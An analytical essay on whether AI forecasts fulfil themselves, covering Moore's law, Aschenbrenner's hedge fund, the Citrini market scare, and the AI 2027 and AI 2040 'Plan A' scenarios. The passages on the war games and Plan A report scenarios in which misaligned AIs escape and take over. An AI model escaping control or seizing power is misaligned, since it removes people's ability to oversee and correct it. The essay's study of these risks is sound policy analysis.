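In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps stating what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve and by when.

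A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and measuring equipment from many separate companies, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has wasted its money. The roadmaps gave these companies a shared date, so they could all invest at once. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to meet the date also had to meet it or lose customers. Moore later described his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

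However, the trend was about six years old when Moore described it, so his article did not start it. The cost of solar panels also fell fairly steadily for decades before that industry had a comparable roadmap. And belief in the schedule could not keep the industry on it. Intel expected its 10-nanometre chips around 2016 but did not mass-produce them until 2019. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The industry probably kept paying for them partly because everyone expected the next doubling. Moore's law therefore seems to have influenced when each improvement arrived and how much companies spent to get it, more than whether it was possible.

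Both precedents had features that AI scenarios lack. The option formula showed readers a specific profitable trade and let them check the result within days. The roadmaps specified which supplier had to act and in which year. *AI 2027* gave investors neither a specific trade nor a named supplier with a date, although one writer of AI forecasts later supplied the trades himself.

### From essay to hedge fund

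Besides arguing for an American race against China, *Situational Awareness* predicted that companies would build vastly larger data centres and run short of electricity for them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm with the same name as the essay. The firm's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a study of the firm's filings. By October 2025 the firm was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). The fund bet on the shortages the essay predicted by buying shares in power companies and Bitcoin miners (Goldman (2026), *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). Bitcoin miners already have large electricity supplies, which they can use for AI computers.

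Over 60 per cent of the $13.68 billion that news stories said the fund "managed" was bets against chipmakers' shares. The figure comes from the fund's filing for the end of March 2026. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of it was the face value of put options on AI chip companies. Put options gain when a share falls, and they cost much less than their face value, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the fund's size.

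The clearest sign that the fund could move a price came on 28 May 2026, when it disclosed a $2.6 billion stake in Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Reuters' *Nebius shares jump more than 10%* (2026) covered the reaction before the market opened, and Nishant (2026) reported a 9 per cent rise during trading. Given the size of the stake, that rise added more than $4 billion to the value of Nebius, which is more than the stake itself was worth. Nebius had no more computing power than the day before, so other investors were probably copying someone they considered a good forecaster, though other news could also explain a single day's rise.

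Being watched also made the fund easy to attack. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what happened when investors lost confidence in AI shares that July. The fund was reportedly borrowing three to four dollars for each of its own. A fund with $1 of its own money and $3 of loans holds $4 of shares, so a 17 per cent fall costs it about two-thirds of its own money. Rival traders worked out which shares the fund owned and bet against them, expecting that it would have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral, it sold shares to raise the cash, and the sales pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", though Merton's depositors, unlike the fund, had not borrowed the money they stood to lose.

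The fund sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10 per cent below the market price. The fund ended July down 67 per cent for the month but still up 80 per cent for the year, so its value had more than quintupled in the first half. Reports of its peak size range from over $30 billion to $45 billion (Dina, 2026, *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*). American regulators have since demanded records from four of its banks but have not accused anyone of wrongdoing.

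Shares in the companies the fund had owned rose when news of the sale got out (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*). This suggests that fear of forced sales by the fund had been holding the shares down. But they had already been falling for a month, along with much of the technology sector, because of worries about spending and borrowing costs. The fund could move prices for a few days, but there is little sign that it could set their longer-term direction.

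Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the fund's latest filing, for 30 September 2026. The filing lists more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computers, about $90 million in four other companies, and options on others, including Nebius. SharonAI's shares fell by 58 per cent in October, though the fund may have sold its shares before then. The filing leaves out the fund's private investments. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, about 70 per cent of the portfolio was in public companies after Anthropic, the fund's largest private investment, went public.

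Most of this money never reached anyone building AI, because a fund that buys existing shares pays their previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, if a higher share price helps it raise money later. In a funding round, the money goes to the company itself. In February 2026 Aschenbrenner's fund jointly led a $500 million investment in MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, according to the blog digest *Mercury 2 is 13x faster than Claude* (2026). His essay thus led to some direct investment in AI hardware, but the fund mainly made and lost money on a boom that far larger companies were paying for.

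Aschenbrenner is still making forecasts, and in a letter to investors dated 24 November he predicted that full-on superintelligence would arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies would lose their value before then. He also argued for owning Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. A forecaster with money at stake has a strong reason to be right, but he also gains if readers believe him and buy what he already owns, even if he is wrong.

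### A scenario and a bad Monday

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes investment analysis, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" online. The essay looks back from June 2028 on a collapse in which AI agents have replaced much white-collar work. Laid-off workers spend less, loans to software companies go bad, and unemployment passes 10 per cent. AI agents also find ways to avoid card companies' fees. The introduction describes the essay as a scenario, not a prediction.

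Share prices fell the next day. The figures for individual companies come from The Edge Singapore and Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, and those for the indexes from Beams (2026), in *Report on impact of AI triggers market turmoil*.

| Shares or index | Fall on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 13% |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | more than 9% |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | at least 6% |
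| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | at least 4% |
| Dow Jones | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq | 1.1% |
| S&P 500 | 1% |

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Other news may also have contributed. The same day, Anthropic announced that its programming tool could modernise COBOL, an old computer language that runs mainly on IBM machines, as Digital Today notes. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, and the announcement explains that fall at least as well as the essay does. Nassim Taleb, known for his writing on rare disasters, warned of bankruptcies among software companies. TheStreet Pro says the financial media spent most of the day blaming bad news about President Trump's tariffs.

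Investors had been selling such shares for months. The average company selling software by subscription had lost 38 per cent of its value in a year, according to *Outpacing Change* (Esposito, 2026), a client letter from the trading firm Citadel Securities dated five days before the essay. FTSE Russell attributes a sell-off in early February to new Anthropic tools for legal, financial and sales work. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had also posted an essay that month telling white-collar workers to be afraid. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 85 million views by the end of February.

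Economists use event studies to separate a piece of news from everything else that moves a share. They first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

abnormal return = R − (α + βM),

where R is the share's actual return, M is the market's, β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose IBM has an α of zero and a β of 0.7. With the S&P 500 down 1 per cent, IBM should have fallen by 0.7 per cent, which leaves 12.3 points unexplained. If its unexplained moves are normally about 1.5 points a day, chance is a very poor explanation.

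This calculation removes the effect of the tariffs, to the extent that they affected all shares alike. It shows that something specific to IBM moved its shares, but not whether investors were reacting to Citrini's essay or to the COBOL news. A better test would leave IBM out and compare companies named in the essay with very similar companies that it did not name. Even that test might not isolate the essay's effect, because Citrini presumably named companies that AI agents seemed likely to hurt, and Taleb's warning or an Anthropic product would hurt the same ones. Visa and Mastercard would also not be independent pieces of evidence, because their shares usually move together.

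Minute-by-minute prices would help show whether investors were responding to the essay's arguments. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) says that the essay had spread across trading desks before people cited it as the cause of a mid-afternoon sell-off on Monday. If investors were responding to its arguments, most of the fall should have come when the market opened. A delay fits better with traders noticing that others were taking the essay seriously, or with journalists looking for a cause after the fall had begun.

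*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study covering those days, examined about 30 companies around an AI event on Tuesday 24 February. It wasn't designed to test the essay. Companies selling AI had abnormal returns close to zero on average, while financial companies that use it did worse. Because the main results cover Monday to Wednesday, they cannot separate the effect of the event from any effect of Citrini's essay.

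The reports linking the falls to Citrini came out within days, too soon to show whether the shares recovered for good. A quick rebound would suggest that readers had overreacted but would not prove it, since Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that same week (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). A lasting fall could equally mean that the essay was right or that AI kept improving. Investors learn from products as well as stories. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive ones by more around major model releases, though much of their advantage built up gradually between releases.

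The essay probably made the share prices of some companies it named fall further that day. It explained how each business would lose money, so traders could act on it at once, as they could with the option formula. But their reaction did little to bring the scenario about, since a lower share price for American Express does not make mass unemployment in 2028 more likely.

### Does belief in short timelines shorten them?

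Forecasts could have a larger effect through investment in AI. The argument is that people who expect transformative AI soon also expect large profits soon, so they invest. Companies spend the money on computing power, which they use to train better models. More people see those models, conclude that transformative AI is near, and invest too.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion that they and Oracle have committed in future years. The case that AI scenarios prompted this spending is weak, because these companies can see their own sales and test their own models, and do not need a scenario to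 learn that customers want AI.

A rough calculation shows how much a text would have to achieve. Suppose that the computing power available for AI grows fourfold each year, and that progress depends only on computing power. Raising it by a fraction x above its normal path then brings every milestone forward by

12 × ln(1 + x) / ln 4 months.

Doubling computing power brings AI forward by six months, and adding 10 per cent brings it forward by about three and a half weeks. Aschenbrenner's fund, at its largest reported size of $45 billion, equalled about 6 per cent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. If all of it had gone into new data centres, it would have brought AI forward by about two weeks, but most of it went to people selling shares.

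If investors' shared confidence in AI keeps spending growing, it could affect progress far more than any one fund does. If computing power only doubled each year, the progress expected in three years would take six. This suggests that investors' confidence can change the date of transformative AI by years, while a single essay changes it by days or weeks unless it changes that confidence. The calculation leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, which would make extra computing power more valuable, and better algorithms, which would make it matter less.

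### The scenario as an investor pitch

Some critics of *AI 2027* say that OpenAI could use the scenario's assumptions in a pitch to investors. In the scenario, more computing power reliably produces more capable systems, coding tools soon speed up research, and one American company stays ahead, in one ending with the help of its rivals' computers. On this view, the authors' experience at OpenAI doesn't answer the criticism, because someone can leave a company over safety and still share its beliefs about how AI develops.

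The reply is that *AI 2027* explicitly disclaims any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy, that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he distrusted its approach to safety, and that one of the two endings kills everyone. The scenario's leading company could also be Google or Anthropic without much change to the plot. These points answer a charge of bad faith well, but they are weaker against the claim that investors will use the optimistic half of the story, since an investor can believe the growth forecast and assume that somebody will prevent the fatal ending.

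An assumption's usefulness in selling shares doesn't affect whether it is true. Progress was ahead of *AI 2027*'s timeline by late 2026, so its assumptions about computing power and research look better than they did when critics first objected. They could also have attracted money, but nobody has identified an investment that the scenario caused. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, is on record as having used his forecast to raise a fund.

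### What money cannot buy quickly

Extra money speeds up AI only if there is something to buy. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency reported that delays in connecting to the grid, and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, were limiting the growth of data centres. Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support. Voters are another obstacle. On 3 November they sided against data centres in almost all of 41 local ballot measures.

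When supply is fixed in the short run, two companies bidding for the same memory chips only raise the price. Suppliers and their early shareholders gain, so an investor can profit from the AI boom without speeding it up. High prices pay for new factories and power stations, but these take years to build. A scenario that attracts investment this year may therefore have most of its effect on computing power after the date it predicts.

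Revenue sets a slower limit on AI spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). That is far more than most forecasters had expected but still small compared with the spending, even allowing for the cloud companies' other customers. The spending has left Alphabet and Meta with more cash going out than coming in, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Shareholders can wait if a forecast comes true late, but the companies must pay interest on their bonds on fixed dates.

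According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report in late November that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A deal between Meta and the chipmaker AMD, described in *Mercury 2 is 13x faster than Claude*, shows what circular can mean. Meta agreed to buy AMD chips in a deal worth over $100 billion, and AMD gave Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. AMD's shares rose by 9 per cent on the news. Meta's chips effectively cost it less as AMD's shares rise, so a fall in the shares would make the chips more expensive just when money was harder to raise.

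Investors' pessimism can therefore also be self-fulfilling. If they decide that transformative AI is further off, shares fall, borrowing becomes more expensive, companies build fewer data centres, and AI arrives later. The Bank also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Its warning may make a crash less likely by leading banks to lend more carefully, but it could help to start one if enough banks take fright at once.

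## How authors write for readers who can act

At least since Vance read *AI 2027*, writers of AI scenarios have had to choose their words knowing that the people they describe may read them, as a central bank does when it warns about banks. What these writers say about their choices, and what they change from one text to the next, is good evidence of the reactions they want or fear, but much weaker evidence of how readers react.

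### Keeping a forecast from becoming a recommendation

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a footnote in which the scenario's authors say that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The authors deny doing this and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

The way Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario supports the denial. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped it all and started again. They were not aiming at any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race. They added the slowdown ending, which took several attempts, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast than the slowdown ending, which is more of a search for a way out. They also offered thousands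 of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which suggests they did not want everyone to expect the same future.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that he and his co-authors depicted what they thought most likely on large questions such as timelines, misalignment and the government's role. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal, and Lifland recalls giving this perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. A story made up of likely details can still be unlikely, since ten independent details with an 80 per cent chance each will all come true only about 11 per cent of the time.

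AI 2027 says in a note partway through the story that the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Someone who knows only the title will miss this. Kokotajlo later said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

AI 2027 calls its leading American company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and it invents a name for China's leading company too, but it uses the real names of both countries. Executives can read about OpenBrain without feeling accused, but officials in Beijing are reading predictions about their own government. If the danger is that governments will misjudge each other, invented names would have been more useful for the countries than for the companies.

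### A hundred war games

The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* continued after it came out. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says his group had run about 100 of them. Players act as governments, companies and the AIs, and each game covers about a year in six or seven turns. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

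In most games, the United States and China race each other, the companies do the same, and the public is angry but achieves little. By the end, the humans have put AIs in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

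Fairly often, though, the two governments suddenly agree to switch off their data centres. They usually do it too late, after an AI has escaped. Kokotajlo concludes that options that look impossible today may quickly become possible in a crisis.

The games that informed *AI 2027* are weak evidence about what real governments would do, because the players don't answer to voters, generals or shareholders. If the players already expected governments to race, the scenario may reflect that expectation.

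### Plan A

*AI 2040* openly recommends its main scenario, whereas a forecast needs to appear neutral. Kokotajlo and colleagues named the scenario Plan A for that reason, though they also consider it "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, AI becomes the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the new president has five broad options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
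| D, "do nothing" or "default" | Lets its companies race to automate AI research as fast as they can |
| C, "burn the lead" | Regulates them, but delays them by no more than a few months so that China cannot overtake |
| B | Does the same as in C and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China |
| S, "shut it all down" | Stops the development of more powerful AI |

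Plan A has four principles. The two countries gain time by banning rapid, automated AI research, so progress continues at roughly its historical pace. They require companies to publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers stay private. They let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody has a monopoly. And they make the progress reversible, so if the deal collapses, neither side can race with all the computing power it has built in the meantime.

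In Kokotajlo's plan, the United States puts new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, so that progress can be reversed. Each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory, which Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction. There is no world regulator, so each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see what it is doing and complain.

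The inspections are the most developed part of the deal. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that both sides monitor. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which helps to set the length of the slowdown. Arms treaties also tend not to last. For both reasons, the deal has to achieve its purpose in ten or twenty years.

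Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install the monitoring equipment. It then resumes at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The governments then pause development and use these AIs to work on alignment. Hardly anyone would experience this as a slowdown. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but only because the alignment work has succeeded by then. If it had not, the pause could have continued.

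Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. He most fears that a regulator will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years, before regulators have much experience.

### Publishing low odds

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual authors' estimates as 3 to 15 per cent, perhaps because that range excludes similar plans. He adds that, by their own analysis, the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

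People who want a plan to be self-fulfilling have a reason to exaggerate its chances, because politicians prefer to join something that looks likely to succeed. The group gave up some influence over politicians by publishing odds of only 5 to 20 per cent. That estimate accounts for the chance that Washington refuses as well as the chance that China does, and Kokotajlo thinks Washington is, if anything, less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. A hurried reader could mistake the estimate for the chance that China would cooperate, and 5 to 20 per cent is far below the two-thirds that a government needed in the invented race game.

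Being honest that a plan is unlikely to succeed can also help it stay credible through several years without progress. A confident forecast of a treaty by 2029 would look foolish in 2030 if no treaty had been signed.

### What the authors left out for Washington

Alexander wrote much of the prose in *AI 2027* but less of it in *AI 2040*, and the team left him off its list of authors, partly so that he could discuss it with "less PR blowback". He says the group moved its ideas about governing space to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that Washington policymakers would "get weirded out" by a discussion of which kind of auction should allocate galaxies. Someone also warned him not to call the citizens' dividend a universal basic income.

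Anyone can read the supplement, so none of this was secret. The trimming may not have gone far enough. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that politicians would be persuaded by a piece that mentions acausal trade, a speculative kind of bargaining between agents who never communicate. Kokotajlo says many readers were "really freaked out" by the ending. He partly wishes the group had left it out, but he also thinks people ought to face what advanced AI could lead to.

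Most people will never reach the ending. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz predicts that they will reduce the plan to a few sentences, starting with "We should slow down AI development" and the idea of doing so through a deal with China. If he is right, which idea comes first matters much more than whether a chapter moves to a supplement.

Kokotajlo now thinks the group got that order wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "too DC-brained", meaning that it accepted Washington's assumption that the United States can't regulate AI until China does. He wishes it had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already made a sacrifice than from one still racing, and the benefits of regulation would start at once.

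As a first step he suggested limiting research and training to 20 per cent of each company's computing power, which he guessed would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China would catch up only a little, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

### A plan in the drawer

The economist Milton Friedman said that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. Alexander says the AI Futures Project published Plan A with this in mind. He also describes it as a floor for other proposals, so that when a politician proposes banning data centres or abolishing safety rules, voters can ask whether that would lead to a better outcome than Plan A.

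Kokotajlo illustrates how quickly policy can change with the Trump administration, which went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. He also mentions the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Both cases show that governments can reverse themselves, but neither shows them adopting a plan written in advance, and the wartime allies largely improvised.

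*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that events will not follow the plan. It cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings. But Eisenhower commanded the army that would land, while an outside group can't decide which parts of its plan a president will use. A president in a hurry may take only the easy parts.

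In Kokotajlo's war games, the results are much better on average when players start from an informal agreement on something like Plan A. But roughly twice, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. In those games, alignment research made little progress for several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

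### Other ways to present a plan

In his nearcast, Karnofsky works out what to do in one assumed world. This makes his advice specific enough to use, but also makes it sound more confident than advice that covers several worlds, even if the evidence behind it is no better.

Branching endings draw attention to the decision that separates them. In *AI 2027*, a committee chooses whether to keep using a suspicious AI, so any official who reads it can see that such a choice might matter. But everything before the branch looks fixed. The race with China begins well before it, so the race happens in every version of the scenario.

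A recommended path, such as Plan A or *Flight of the Flamingos* at Mont Fleur, invites people to help bring it about, but also makes them wonder how much of it the authors want. Kokotajlo's rule is that everything in Plan A is a prediction except the main recommendations, but he finds grey areas. For example, foreigners in the story receive a smaller dividend than Americans. He would like the payments to be equal eventually, but made them unequal because he thought the United States would do so. The reply to Krier concedes that blurring prediction and recommendation is "an inherent difficulty of the format", but defends the format on the grounds that most AI policy papers avoid making any real claims about the future.

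Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, thinks the blurring does harm. In the story, the governments hand final control to AIs in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science. Ngo can't tell whether the group considers this ideal or the best it could hope for. He worries that politicians can now say even safety advocates want to go this fast, which would make slower, better futures look unrealistic. He advised the group to remove every date after the deal, but it put one in the title.

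A conditional commitment has the form "we will slow down if you do". In Kokotajlo's revised opening, which comes close to this, the United States slows its companies, tells China it has done so, and proposes to agree within four weeks on how China will do something similar. Such an offer doesn't depend on guessing the rival's intentions correctly. In the invented race game, holding back required a lot of trust because a player who held back alone lost so much. If a government could resume racing the moment its rival cheated, and lost nothing in between, any real chance that the rival would hold back would be enough reason to try. No government could react that fast, but better monitoring would shorten the delay. The drawback for authors is that a think tank can only suggest the commitment, which a government has to make.

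*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios. They range from *Slow Burn*, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to *Take-Off*, in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything and countries neglect safety as they race. For the original set, in 2023, officials chose five major uncertainties and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The 2026 version has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from the adoption of AI.

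The scenarios have no probabilities and leave out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test different policies against the same background. This suits Britain, which has little power over how fast the leading companies move, just as Shell's managers had little power over the price of oil. It would suit the American or Chinese government much less, because their decisions determine much of the result.

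A set of scenarios is unlikely to be self-fulfilling because it describes several different outcomes, but it may also have no effect. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each. It would be hard to mistake any of these ten futures for a forecast, but Wack found that Shell's managers could not use even six. If the scenarios have no probabilities attached, a minister can also prepare for whichever future best fits existing policy.

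Authors can also circulate a plan privately, so that they can correct mistakes before anyone acts on them. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, had already raised his main objection when he commented on a draft. However, a private plan can't create a shared expectation between two governments as a published one can. It may also leak, as the Gaither report did, and alarm people more than an open one would have.

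### The case against assuming a race

Ngo objects more broadly, in the essay *Selective optimism*, that the group took an eventual race between the United States and China for granted and then looked for ways to make it safer. This makes racing look like the default and not racing look naive. Krier similarly complains that scenarios in general fix certain assumptions and then make everyone argue within them.

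Plan A's list of options illustrates the problem. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check that it is complying. The list has no separate plan in which the United States seriously regulates its companies for its own reasons and worries about China later. Ngo says the text mentions that possibility only as an aside. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement pointed out that there is also no plan in which the government takes over the AI companies, although the law might allow it and many voters would like it.

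Ngo expects the US and Chinese governments to become cautious well before superintelligence because of domestic politics. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population. Even during the Cold War, he says, Americans were often more concerned with domestic conflicts, such as the one over civil rights.

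That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a country can be absorbed in its own quarrels and still run an arms race. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles while it was fighting over civil rights. Still, Ngo only needs to show that the two countries have not yet settled whether to race, and present evidence about China suggests they have not.

The assumption could also look hostile to outsiders. Plan B involves degrading Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage. It is presented as a poor choice and ranked below Plan A, but a Chinese official might still read it as a list of things Americans are considering, though there is no public evidence that any official has done so.

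Kokotajlo basically agrees that the plan may concede too much by starting from distrust. Alexander says it starts there because two countries that don't trust each other need an agreement neither can cheat on. That is a sound way to design a treaty, but it doesn't address the worry about how describing the countries as enemies affects readers before there is a treaty.

### The case for preparing anyway

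Refusing to plan for a race won't prevent one. If both governments decided tomorrow to stop training new models, they could send inspectors to feel whether the chips were cold, as Kokotajlo suggests, but chips that are switched off can't serve customers either. Equipment that lets a data centre serve customers but not train models would avoid most of that loss, but somebody has to build it first. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to set up monitored data centres would take 6 to 18 months. Developing and making the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. Monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

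Another preparation is to find out where the chips are. Smugglers have brought so many into China that its own government may not know where they all are. China could then sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove it was complying, so Kokotajlo would have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

These measures would be useful even if Ngo is right and both countries are cautious, because cautious governments also need to check on each other. Sabotage and a secret national project, by contrast, make sense only if the other side is racing, and they give it a reason to start if it isn't. A planner can therefore do a good deal to prepare without knowing whether there will be a race.

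### How a hopeful plan can mislead

In the Plan A story, Alexander explains, America makes only good choices while every other country behaves realistically. Dave Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political transformation the policy depends on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before one side destroys the other's data centres, and asks whether the intention is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the present one, and that they would gladly adopt a better design.

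Davidson's objection is more serious because it applies even if the deal begins well. Plan A holds back software while computing power keeps growing. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor G, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

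5^(log₁₀ G).

This gives a factor of 25 in 2033 and about 600 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

The plan protects against this by threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks, and here the same fear would protect the cheat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, and it would come out weaker. In Plan A, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots,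 and both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

Davidson suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres worth trillions. However, better software leaks more easily than hardware and may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read. He is unsure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

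Davidson's argument matters for how people use Plan A, because carrying out only its popular parts could be more dangerous than having no deal. Companies would happily build the data centres, and most governments would welcome a share of the technology, but almost nobody would be eager to make their own economy easy to destroy. The added danger depends on what would have happened otherwise. Davidson points out that if an uncontrolled explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and no explosion would have happened without the extra chips, the plan could make things much worse. Plan A is therefore a plan for one assumed world, in which an explosion is coming soon.

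*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, reports a discussion between Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagree about how soon AI could surpass human experts. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he thought it too early to pause. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. He also considered it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, whereas in July his median had been the end of 2028. The deal in Plan A begins later than either date, so its timetable is already too late by his forecast.

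The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both said that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that if superintelligence will need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.
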